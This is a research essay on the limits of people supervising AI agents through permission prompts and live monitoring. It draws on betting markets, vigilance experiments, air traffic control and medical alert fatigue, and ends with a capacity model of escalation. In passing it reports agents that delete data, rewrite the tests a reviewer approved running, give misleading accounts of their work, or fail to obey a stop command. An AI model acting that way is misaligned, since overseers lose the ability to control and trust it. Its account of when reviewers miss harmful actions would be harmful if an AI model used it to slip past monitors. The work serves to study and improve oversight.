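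On Betfair, a British betting exchange, people bet against each other instead of against a bookmaker. The odds they agree on imply a probability, so odds of 2 to 1 against a player mean a one-in-three chance of winning. Brown's *Information Processing Constraints and Asset Mispricing* studied second-by-second odds from 14 men's matches at Wimbledon, from the quarter-finals onwards in 2011 and 2012. Bettors could back a player to win, or back an exact score of 3–0, 3–1 or 3–2 in sets. A player can win only by one of those scores, so their three probabilities should add up to the player's chance of winning. At the start of the 2012 final, the odds on Andy Murray to win implied a 33.1% chance, and the probabilities implied by the odds on his three winning scores added up to 33.9%.

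The average gap between the two figures was 0.006 (0.6 percentage points) before play and 0.053 during play, a rise of about ninefold. Brown's regression, which allows each match its own baseline, gives a rise of more than tenfold. One match, the quarter-final between Tsonga and Kohlschreiber, accounts for much of both increases. The gap grew by 0.30 in that match, compared with between 0.01 and 0.06 in the other 13. The median increase was 0.027, still more than four times the average gap before play.

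Anyone who changes the odds on Murray after a point has seen the point. The exact-score bets depend on the same information but require more thought. Winning a point almost never makes a player less likely to win the match, but it can make a 3–0 win more likely and a 3–2 win less likely. Brown found that bettors kept the odds on the winner up to date and let the exact-score odds lag. During play, the exact-score odds changed less often than the odds on the winner, after allowing for how often each changed before the match. When the two disagreed, it was mostly the exact-score odds that later changed to match. The gap was larger when the match was close and just after an important point, when bettors had most to work out.

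To test whether the extra reasoning was responsible, Brown looked at periods when the opponent had already won two sets. The player could then win only by 3–2, so the two bets were the same and the second needed no extra thought. The gap was less than half as large during these periods, which made up about 9% of play. Part of this drop may have occurred because a single price contains less error than three added together.

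Some of the gap during play has causes other than limited attention. Betfair charged 2% to 5% commission on winnings, so a bettor often couldn't profit from a gap of less than about five percentage points. But the same commission applied before play, when the gap was tiny. The exact-score market also had fewer bets, and some of its odds made no sense. At one point, the odds on a player's three winning scores added up to a 151% chance of winning. Leaving out readings above 100% only reduced the average increase from 0.050 to 0.047.

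### Following two things at once

The Wimbledon schedule also let Brown test the effect of distraction. Each quarter-final overlapped with another for much of its length, but no other men's singles match overlapped with a semi-final or final. The gap grew by 0.076 on average in the quarter-finals and by 0.016 in the later rounds. Excluding the match between Tsonga and Kohlschreiber, the quarter-final average is about 0.039, still more than twice the figure for the later rounds.

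But later rounds also tend to involve more evenly matched players, and the effect of a simultaneous match was larger when Brown adjusted for how close each match was. Later rounds may also attract more bettors, whose money would help keep the odds consistent, and the comparison does not adjust for that. With 14 matches, the result is only suggestive.

It does fit laboratory research on doing two things at once, which Brown summarises. Even when each task is only to press the right button after a signal, people become slower and less accurate as the two signals come closer together. One explanation is that the tasks share a limited pool of mental capacity. Another is that both tasks need the same mental process, which handles one at a time, so one task has to wait.

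If someone supervising two agents shares mental capacity between them, both agents get poorer judgments. If the tasks queue instead, one agent gets proper attention while the other waits. The wait is harmless if that agent has stopped for approval, but not if it is still deleting things. Brown also cites evidence that similar tasks interfere with each other more, so several copies of the same coding agent might be harder to supervise than a mix of different ones.

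Even one agent can divide a person's attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe, and that they often can't keep up in real time. This problem is separate from the decline in attention over a long watch, because it can begin with the first prompt.

### Do bettors misjudge a goal?

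Researchers still disagree about whether bettors judge football goals correctly, even though a goal is easier to interpret than a point in tennis and data are available on thousands of matches.

Odds can keep changing after a goal even when they are correct. A team that leads 1–0 becomes more likely to win with every minute that passes without another goal, so its price should keep rising. Reade and Croxson, in *Information and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying goals scored just before half-time. Nothing happens on the pitch during the break, so a correct price should not move. They found that prices adjusted quickly and fully, with no drift during the break. However, this method would miss any error that stayed in the price throughout half-time. The sample was also small, at 53 matches by a later count.

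Choi and Hui (2012), in *The Role of Surprise*, compared the odds after the first goal with the final results of 2,017 matches. They measured how surprising a goal was by how much more likely the other team had been, a minute earlier, to win. When a goal was expected or only moderately surprising, bettors underreacted, so the odds understated the scoring team's chance of winning. When it was very surprising, they overreacted. For example, suppose a team scores first after being 50 percentage points more likely than its opponent to win. If its odds two minutes later imply an 80% chance of winning, its true chance is about 85% by their estimates.

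These errors shrank by about 40% a minute and had mostly gone after five minutes. Betting against them made a 2.8% profit after commission at two minutes, but no clear profit at six. The evidence is weaker for overreaction than for underreaction. Overreaction appears in Choi and Hui's statistical models, but the number of matches won after very surprising goals did not differ significantly from what the odds implied.

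*Informational efficiency and behaviour within in-play prediction markets* (Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton, 2022) found almost the opposite in 1,004 Premier League matches. When a team that bettors had thought unlikely to win scored first, they underrated its chances, especially late in the match. They overrated favourites that scored early. The errors were largest 20 seconds after the goal and still present at five minutes, although for away teams they were not statistically significant at one minute. The odds on the team that had conceded showed no clear error.

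The studies may disagree partly because their bettors held different beliefs before the match. Bettors in Angelini and colleagues' sample already underrated longshots before kick-off, when they had plenty of time to think. Backing every home team whose odds put its chance below about 24% would have returned 40% before commission. Choi and Hui found no such error before kick-off. A bettor who underrates a team before the match will probably still underrate it after it scores, and time pressure does not explain that part of the error. But Angelini and colleagues estimated that the bias usually grew when a longshot scored, so they do not attribute all of it to earlier beliefs.

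The best attempt to separate the two, *How Market Prices React to Information* (Gauriot and Page, 2020), compared 970 shots that hit the goalpost and went in with 4,206 that hit it and bounced out. When shots are taken from almost the same spot, whether they go in is close to luck. The misses show how wrong prices were without a goal, so any extra error after a goal must come from the reaction to it. In the first bets after the shot, the scoring team's price was too low by an extra 1.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.5 to 3.1, which is consistent with no misjudgment.

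Gauriot and Page found one large exception. When a goal broke a tie in the last 15 minutes, the scoring team's price was initially 17 percentage points too low, and a smaller error remained five minutes later. The result held up after they corrected for testing 132 situations. The error may have more to do with bettors' limited money than with their judgment. Late goals of this kind led to about £86,000 of betting on average, compared with £17,000 for a typical goal, and bettors who had already spent most of their budgets could not push the price far enough. When Gauriot and Page repeated the analysis without using the misses for comparison, they seemed to find underreaction in several other situations, but most of it was probably bias that existed before the goal.

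Gauriot and Page give the strongest evidence of the four football studies because they use 7,703 matches and a proper comparison group. They mostly support Reade and Croxson. Bettors as a group usually judge a goal correctly almost at once. This is consistent with the tennis results, because everyone notices a goal and knows which team it helps, whereas the exact-score bets needed further reasoning. An agent's request to delete a live database resembles a goal in this respect. The request to send report.csv is harder to judge than a goal or an exact-score bet, because its meaning depended on something the agent had done several steps earlier.

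Football bettors also get a short pause, because Betfair suspends betting after a goal. Choi and Hui say the pause lasts about two minutes, while Angelini and colleagues say it is typically a few seconds. If the longer figure is right, the football results are weak evidence about decisions as quick as those in Yan's experiment, where people spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

### From a crowd of bettors to one reviewer

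Like the bettors, someone approving an agent's actions under time pressure will probably deal with the obvious question and put off the one that needs more work. A reviewer may check that the auditor is an approved recipient but never check what is in the file. The betting results can't be used to estimate a reviewer's error rate, because a gap of 5.3 percentage points between two prices does not mean that a hurried reviewer makes 5% more mistakes.

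A lone reviewer is likely to do worse than a betting market, because a market price combines many people's judgments and their separate mistakes partly cancel out. If 100 people each misjudge a probability by about 10 percentage points, independently, their average is typically off by about one point. The bettor who reacts fastest can also correct the price for everyone else. But markets also go wrong in ways that an individual doesn't, for instance when commission makes a small error not worth correcting, so the size of a pricing error is a poor guide to how large one person's error would be.

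Bettors also have more reason to be careful than people reviewing an agent's actions. Bettors lose their own money if they are wrong, and they can skip a difficult bet, whereas a reviewer has to answer a permission prompt or hold up the agent. Even without time pressure, reviewers have an incentive to approve, because blocking a harmless action wastes their time immediately, while approving a harmful one may hurt someone else months later.

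A reviewer answering a permission prompt has one advantage over someone betting during a tennis match, since the prompt can wait for a decision. Someone monitoring an agent live lacks that advantage, so their position is closer to the bettor's.

Bettors also get more feedback than reviewers do. They know the result within hours, and repeated mistakes lose them money. A reviewer who wrongly blocks an action rarely finds out that it would have been fine, and one who approves a harmful action may not hear about it until much later, if at all. With so little feedback, practice can make reviewers faster without improving their judgment.

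An organisation can supply some of the missing feedback by testing its reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends using either invented cases with known answers or real past cases that someone has judged with enough time and resources, then comparing those answers with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. Such tests would also help address a weakness in the research, since Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks.

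Such a test shows how many mistakes reviewers make at work, but not how many of those mistakes hurrying causes. The football studies had the same problem, because bettors had already underrated longshots before kick-off. A reviewer who thinks that agents never delete anything important will approve a bad deletion whether they have ten seconds or ten minutes to decide. To measure the effect of time pressure, the organisation would need to give comparable cases to similar reviewers who are not rushed, preferably before they have got used to working fast.

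## Watching for rare failures: lessons from air traffic control

A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss a harmful action. When an agent nearly always behaves well, most of the actions its reviewer sees need no response, and people are bad at staying alert for rare exceptions. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, mostly with dull laboratory tasks. Air traffic controllers face a version of it at work, and studies of them give some idea of which conditions make it manageable.

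### How detection declines during a watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why radar operators on Royal Air Force planes were missing German submarines. In his laboratory version of their job, observers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and had to report an occasional double jump. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how detection dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, puts the early drop at about 10%. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came within 15 minutes. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

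The clock task resembles live monitoring because the double jump is brief and the observer has to notice it unprompted. A similar decline in vigilance during live approval may partly explain why Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

Researchers have argued for 60 years about what causes the decline. Watchers may get worse at telling signals from everything else (a lower d'), or they may want stronger evidence before they respond (a higher c). They may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from the other two. Suppose Ana, who catches 80% of harmful actions and blocks 2% of acceptable ones, daydreams for a quarter of a session and approves everything while she does. Her hit rate drops to 60% and her false-alarm rate to 1.5%. Her d' appears to fall from 2.9 to 2.4 and her c to rise from 0.6 to 1.0, even though she judges the actions she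 reads as well as before.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes how opinion has changed about why detection declines over time. In the 1960s and 1970s, most experiments pointed to growing reluctance to respond. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman found that hits and false alarms declined in all four versions of a listening task, but sensitivity (d') fell in only one. In that version, the sounds came quickly, at 30 a minute, and listeners had to compare each with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found some loss of sensitivity in the large majority.

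In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that much of this loss was actually a growing reluctance to report targets, in tasks where false alarms were already too rare to fall. They asked people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For some participants, the stream also included other creatures, which were more likely to be mistaken for targets. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures, reluctance still grew over time but sensitivity did not fall. Critics replied that Thomson's group had ignored large parts of the earlier research. Later work that estimated lapses of attention separately has given mixed results. One experiment found that reluctance, loss of sensitivity and lapses all contributed, while a reanalysis of a larger dataset found evidence that lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

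Growing reluctance to report signals has the most consistent support, and some of that reluctance may be reasonable. A 1978 analysis of 30 studies suggested that people expect too many signals at first, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Someone supervising a new agent will probably adjust in the same way. People watching commands scroll past may also lose sensitivity, because they have to compare each command with what they remember of the user's instructions. Roughly the same combination of a fast pace and reliance on memory lowered d' in Parasuraman's experiment, although judging a command is very different from judging the loudness of a tone.

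Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so telling staff to stay vigilant while they supervise agents is unlikely to help much.

It is less clear whether supervisors need an easier job or a more interesting one. Hemmerich and colleagues review evidence that demanding tasks exhaust people and that monotonous ones let their minds drift. One experiment found no decline when mental load was moderate, but other researchers have not always been able to reproduce this.

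The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement results largely from making people sit through artificial, pointless watches. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, citing similar declines among people supervising self-driving cars and in military surveillance. But they also cite research in which the sensitivity of people reading mammograms did not decline with time. The decrement is common but not inevitable, and people may resist it better when they care about the result.

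### Why people miss rare targets

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and say whether it was there. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. It matters for live approval because a permission prompt, like the images in these searches, stays on the screen until someone answers it.

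Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers in the laboratory, compared with 30% in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

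The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an even larger gap in a game whose players searched for 78 illegal items that appeared at very different rates.

| | Frequency of common targets | Common targets missed | Frequency of rare targets | Rare targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe's laboratory search | 50% | 7% | 1% | 30% |
| Mammograms | 50% | 12% | about 1% | 30% |
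| Search game | more than 1% | 8% | less than 0.15% | 73% |

The hospital comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity. Calling back a healthy patient in the clinic causes worry and further tests, but in the laboratory it has no consequences, so the radiologists had a separate reason to be more reluctant to call patients back in the clinic. Their false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. If only their reluctance had changed, a drop of that size would go with a rise in misses from 12% to about 17%, but misses rose to 30%. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, but the false-alarm rates come from only 50 healthy cases and are too imprecise to show whether they did.

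Across the research as a whole, people miss rare targets mainly because they become more reluctant to report them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when striking results are more likely to be published. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

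An experiment with 60 people suggests that people often miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had people search 1,420 times for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of the searches for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, target frequency added little to most of their predictions. But mind wandering also increased false alarms, whereas people usually make fewer of them when targets are rare, so it can't be the whole explanation, and Dewis and colleagues don't claim that it is.

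The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right increased detection of rare targets, but false alarms rose as well.

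Feedback can also make matters worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant when they received feedback after every search, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing had been there. Telling reviewers after each approval that the action turned out fine might have the same effect. Planting known bad actions and telling reviewers which ones they missed is closer to the remedy that worked. The hospital study shows that an organisation can plant cases discreetly, since none of the radiologists reported recognising one during their normal work.

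### When automation does the looking

In the tasks so far, people had to do the searching themselves. When automation takes over the search, they may be less prepared for its failures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* connects AI agents with what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does on its own, the less practice its operator has and the less they know about the situation when it fails. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which means noticing and understanding what is going on around you. Automation complacency is the related tendency to check a system less because it has usually been right.

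General Aviation News (2009) describes an experiment by Sethumadhavan, who trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation. When the automation failed, those who had used more of it were less able to detect collisions. The participants were not professional controllers, so they had little experience to rely on.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight. Under this proposed system, pilots would choose their own course, height and speed and be mainly responsible for keeping clear of other aircraft. Controllers would step in only if two aircraft came too close. Someone who lets an AI agent work and watches for trouble is in much the same position.

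The controllers had an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second it was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. Metzger and Parasuraman's results are therefore a reason to expect complacency among experts too, but one conflict isn't enough to tell how often an imperfect aid does more harm than good. An aid that detects many conflicts people would miss could still be worth having, even if people miss more of the conflicts it doesn't detect.

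### Did false alerts make controllers ignore true ones?

Controllers also receive conflict alerts, which are automatic warnings that two aircraft may be about to come too close. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of these alerts were needless at US centres handling aircraft en route between airports, and 44% at those handling traffic around airports. For warnings that an aircraft was too low, the en-route figure was 91%.

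In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined whether frequent false alerts lead controllers to ignore alerts. They used radar recordings around 497 alerts from real operations at five facilities, and checked whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course or height in response, how long that took, and whether the aircraft ended up too close. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, but facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed responses, slower responses or more cases of aircraft getting too close.

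This is good evidence that professionals can tolerate a high rate of false alerts, because it comes from their normal work. But comparing five facilities would not reveal a small effect, and the facilities with more false alerts may have differed in other ways, such as how busy they were.

Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers often acted before the alert came, because they were already following the aircraft and the alert only backed up their own judgment. In the Metzger and Parasuraman simulation, pilots had taken over much of the work of keeping aircraft apart, and controllers were the backup. The two results are compatible if false alerts do little harm to people who are already doing the job, while automation weakens the performance of people who have stopped doing it. A user who leaves an agent to work and waits for a prompt is closer to the second group.

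False alerts were also much less common in the Wickens study than among permission prompts. About half of the conflict alerts were true, so ignoring them would have been reckless. Some controllers face a false-alert rate closer to that of permission prompts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace were false. The reassuring result from the five facilities may not hold for those controllers, or for people who override warnings all day.

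### What controllers have that an agent's supervisor lacks

En-route controllers usually have to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Medium-term tools look up to about 20 minutes ahead for pairs of aircraft predicted to break this rule, while short-term alerts typically give two minutes' warning or less. *Human-automation Collaboration Strategies* (Lundberg, Svensson and colleagues, 2015) used eye tracking to study how much attention controllers gave to two medium-term tools and how they combined the tools with their own monitoring.

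Most flights need little intervention, but controllers accept each one into their airspace, speak to the pilot and hand it on to the next controller, so they have a reason to keep track of it even when nothing is wrong. British rules have also long limited controllers to about two hours of duty before a half-hour break. In laboratory tasks, the vigilance decrement is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, so breaks this far apart would come too late to prevent it. Actively handling each flight probably does more than the breaks to keep controllers alert.

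When two aircraft come too close, investigators can replay the radar data and radio conversations to work out why. Reviewers can investigate an AI agent's actions in a similar way if the trace records what happened and not just the agent's own account, which can be misleading.

Air traffic controllers have minutes of warning, a large advantage over someone monitoring an agent live. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each are still 160 nautical miles apart ten minutes before they would meet, whereas an agent can delete a folder in less than a second. Live approval gives the reviewer more time than a controller has, because a proposed deletion can wait, even until tomorrow, unlike an aircraft in flight. Someone who wants to monitor an agent without approving every action could get some of the same benefit by delaying its riskier actions for a few minutes, or by staging them.

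Controllers and pilots also share a picture of each aircraft's position, height, heading and speed, and pilots repeat instructions back so that the controller can catch misunderstandings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a much messier picture for an agent's supervisor, with long information that arrives quickly and is spread across components that can change or disappear. An agent's plan is more like a flight plan than a radar track because it shows what the agent is supposed to do, though developers often treat it as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. To see what the agent did, the supervisor needs software outside the agent's control to record which files it changed and which messages it sent.

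Controllers also train for years and have to qualify for the particular airspace they handle, whereas anyone can start supervising an agent without showing that they understand its work. Even experts may supervise work outside their field. For example, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that an experienced developer may rely too much on an agent when it writes in a programming language the developer doesn't know well.

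A controller who suspects a conflict can tell one pilot to turn, climb, descend or change speed. These manoeuvres are familiar and usually cause little disruption, so controllers can reasonably use them early, on weak evidence. Many agent supervisors can only let the agent continue, or stop it and repair half-finished work. Because a needless stop is so disruptive, they have good reason to wait until they are surer something is wrong. They also can't count on the agent to obey, as Yue found. A reliable pause button, or a command that moves items awaiting deletion into a holding folder, would let them intervene with less disruption, much as a controller can with a small turn.

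Finally, controllers watching for conflicts have one well-defined kind of failure to find. Software can calculate whether two aircraft are too close, and an investigator can check the answer later. An agent can fail in many ways, such as deleting the wrong file, overspending, revealing a secret or emailing the wrong person, and whether an action is wrong often depends on what the user meant. This variety also makes each kind of failure rarer. If 5 in 1,000 actions are harmful and the harm is spread evenly over ten kinds, each kind appears in 0.05% of actions. That is well below 0.15%, the threshold for the rarest items in the search game, and players found only 27% of those items. An organisation could make the job more like a controller's by giving a reviewer one kind of failure to look for, such as payments to new accounts, and using other checks for the rest.

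## Alert fatigue and the limited capacity of a reviewer

About half of the conflict alerts in the five-facility study of air traffic controllers were true. A much smaller share of the warnings that doctors get when they prescribe drugs by computer is useful, and in many hospitals doctors dismiss about nine out of ten of them. People usually call this alert fatigue, but the term covers at least three problems that need different remedies.

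One cause of alert fatigue is habituation, which Vance, Kirwan and colleagues define in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* as a decreased response to a repeated warning. It can happen even if every warning is true, and the response usually recovers after a break. A second cause is learned distrust. Someone who has seen 50 false alerts will reasonably expect the next one to be false too, even after a break. A third is overload, when people get more alerts than they have time or attention to read. They would miss some even if every alert were new and true.

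Changing a warning's appearance may counter habituation, but it won't help someone who has correctly learned that the warnings are nearly always wrong. That person needs more accurate warnings, while someone who is overloaded needs fewer.

Permission prompts could plausibly cause all three, because they look alike, mostly concern harmless actions, and are numerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found live approval in 15 of 21 agent products and notes that a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts.

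### When doctors are right to override

Hospital software checks each prescription and warns about allergies, unsafe doses or drugs that interact badly. Doctors can override an alert and go ahead with the order. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Experts who checked the overrides afterwards judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate.

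A high override rate does not reliably show that prescribers are ignoring good advice. In one intensive-care study in the review, prescribers overrode 97% of renal alerts, which warn that a drug or dose may not suit a patient's kidneys. The experts considered 88% of the sampled overrides appropriate. In an outpatient study, *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78% of the alerts, but 29% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. Although the two studies used different alerts and criteria, the prescribers who overrode more often seem to have had better reasons.

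The intensive-care prescribers overrode only 2.3% of the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, so they had not stopped reading alerts altogether either. Learned distrust of one kind of alert could produce such a large difference between two kinds in the same units, but general exhaustion would not.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) gives enough detail to score doctors in the same way as people who review agents. It covers 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse used each patient's record to judge whether the alert was relevant and whether the doctor had responded well. They could not judge the response in six cases. The other 376 divide as follows.

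| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 28 |
| Irrelevant alert | 8 | 340 | 348 |

The doctors overrode 93% of the alerts, and a doctor who made no mistakes would have overridden almost the same share. But the doctors overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that mattered. If following an alert counts as blocking an action, they had a hit rate of 46%, a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and a d' of about 1.9. That d' is close to the one for people approving every action in Yan's experiment. Someone who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right in 348 of these 376 cases, five fewer than the doctors.

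Park and colleagues deliberately chose alerts that doctors often overrode, so other alerts in the same system may be more useful. The alerts didn't require a response, and some doctors may never have noticed them. The judges agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant, and less about which responses were appropriate.

Even alerts with the most serious label can be mostly needless. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* counted 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts at a teaching hospital, of which prescribers overrode 88%. Pharmacists who later reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. Half of the alerts came from one pairing of two kinds of blood thinner. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, but in those cases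 the doctor had not acted.

Those few bad overrides can harm patients. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at harm, and all five found more harm from drugs when prescribers overrode alerts inappropriately. But pressing doctors to override fewer alerts would be a mistake, because most of the additional alerts they accepted would give bad advice. Pressing people to refuse more permission prompts would backfire in the same way.

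### More alerts, and the same alerts again

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is one of the few attempts to separate the causes of alert fatigue. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so that rate had little room to fall.

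Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, so being busy did not seem to be the problem in itself.

Ancker and colleagues read this as support for overload, but they count the effort of dealing with uninformative alerts as part of overload, so their explanation partly overlaps with learned distrust. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, the opposite of what overload would lead us to expect. Ancker and colleagues suspect that these clinicians' patients were taking many drugs and differed in other ways.

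Ignoring reminders may also produce more of them. A vaccination reminder that a clinician dismisses will probably reappear at the patient's next visit, so clinicians who ignore reminders for any reason would get more reminders and more repeats. The outpatient study of renal alerts has the same problem, because doctors who keep prescribing the same drug keep setting off the same alert. In that study, prescribers who received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, and the rest overrode 70% on average. These studies show that alert volume and overriding are correlated, but they don't show how much of the overriding is due to volume.

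Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats if they had overridden it the first time, but only 52% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Much of this could be sensible, because a doctor who has decided that a drug combination is safe for a patient doesn't need to reconsider it every month. But a habit of dismissing repeats becomes dangerous if the patient's condition changes and the alert looks the same as before. Similarly, someone who has approved 20 requests from an agent to run the test suite may not notice that the agent has since rewritten the tests.

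Removing needless alerts lowers the override rate, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people pay more attention to the alerts that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where the pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. If pharmacists had been overriding 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 of those 93, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%, without responding differently to any alert. A better test is whether people catch more of the alerts that matter. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the prompts that a model had picked out did not catch more of them.

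Comparing accurate alerts with inaccurate ones would give better evidence of learned distrust. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* covers primary care practices that had screened their drug-interaction alerts to minimize unimportant ones. Prescribers there accepted 40% of the alerts, compared with less than 1% in New York. The two settings differed in many other ways, though, and the New York figure also includes allergy alerts.

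The evidence for habituation is weaker. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each, and responses to only one of them peaked early and then fell. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. In another study they cite, doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. This could be habituation, but the doctors may also have learned that few of their patients were suitable.

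Monthly averages would also miss any habituation that develops within an hour and fades overnight. Vance and colleagues point out that earlier experiments on security warnings covered only single sessions, so they could not measure habituation over longer periods. The fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers also occurred within a session, so it does not contradict the results for new reminders.

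### Browser warnings that people obey

Web browsers warn people before they open a site that may contain malware or impersonate another site. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt used data from Firefox and Chrome to measure how people responded to more than 25 million real warnings. People continued to the site after about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. When the warning was that the browser could not establish a trustworthy encrypted connection, they continued after a third of warnings in Firefox and, according to WeLiveSecurity's *warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013), 70.2% in Chrome.

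The 70.2% figure is ambiguous in the same way as a hospital override rate. Akhawe and Felt wrote that either people were ignoring valid warnings or Chrome was annoying them with invalid ones. Many of those clicks may have been harmless, because encrypted connections often fail for innocent reasons, such as a site owner forgetting to renew a certificate. The study did not check what each site did after the click, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

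Wang and colleagues compare permission prompts to browser warnings, and write that people click through more than 90% of encryption warnings without reading them. Field data show much lower click-through rates, even for the warning that people ignored most. The figures are also old, and Malkin and Egelman (2018) report in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* that better designs had since persuaded more people to heed warnings, although many people may still not understand them.

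Malware warnings probably work fairly well because most people rarely see them, so a warning is an unusual interruption. Permission prompts are a routine part of using an agent. To get the same response, they would have to appear about as rarely as malware warnings and be correct about as often.

### Why asking about everything can catch less

If people have limited attention, an agent's safety software has to decide what to spend it on. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this decision. A guard scores each action an agent proposes and either lets it run or escalates it, which means sending it to a person for approval. The person's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action, and it depends on the load, the number of actions reviewed so far:

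r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. With C = 25, reliability stays at 1 through the 25th review. It then drops by 0.02 per review, to 0.6 at the 45th and 0.2 at the 65th, and remains at 0.2 after that.

Turan applied this to 125 actions, such as deleting folders and installing packages, and varied how suspicious an action had to be before the guard escalated it. Turan labeled 83 of the actions dangerous enough to need a person's approval or to be blocked.

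| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

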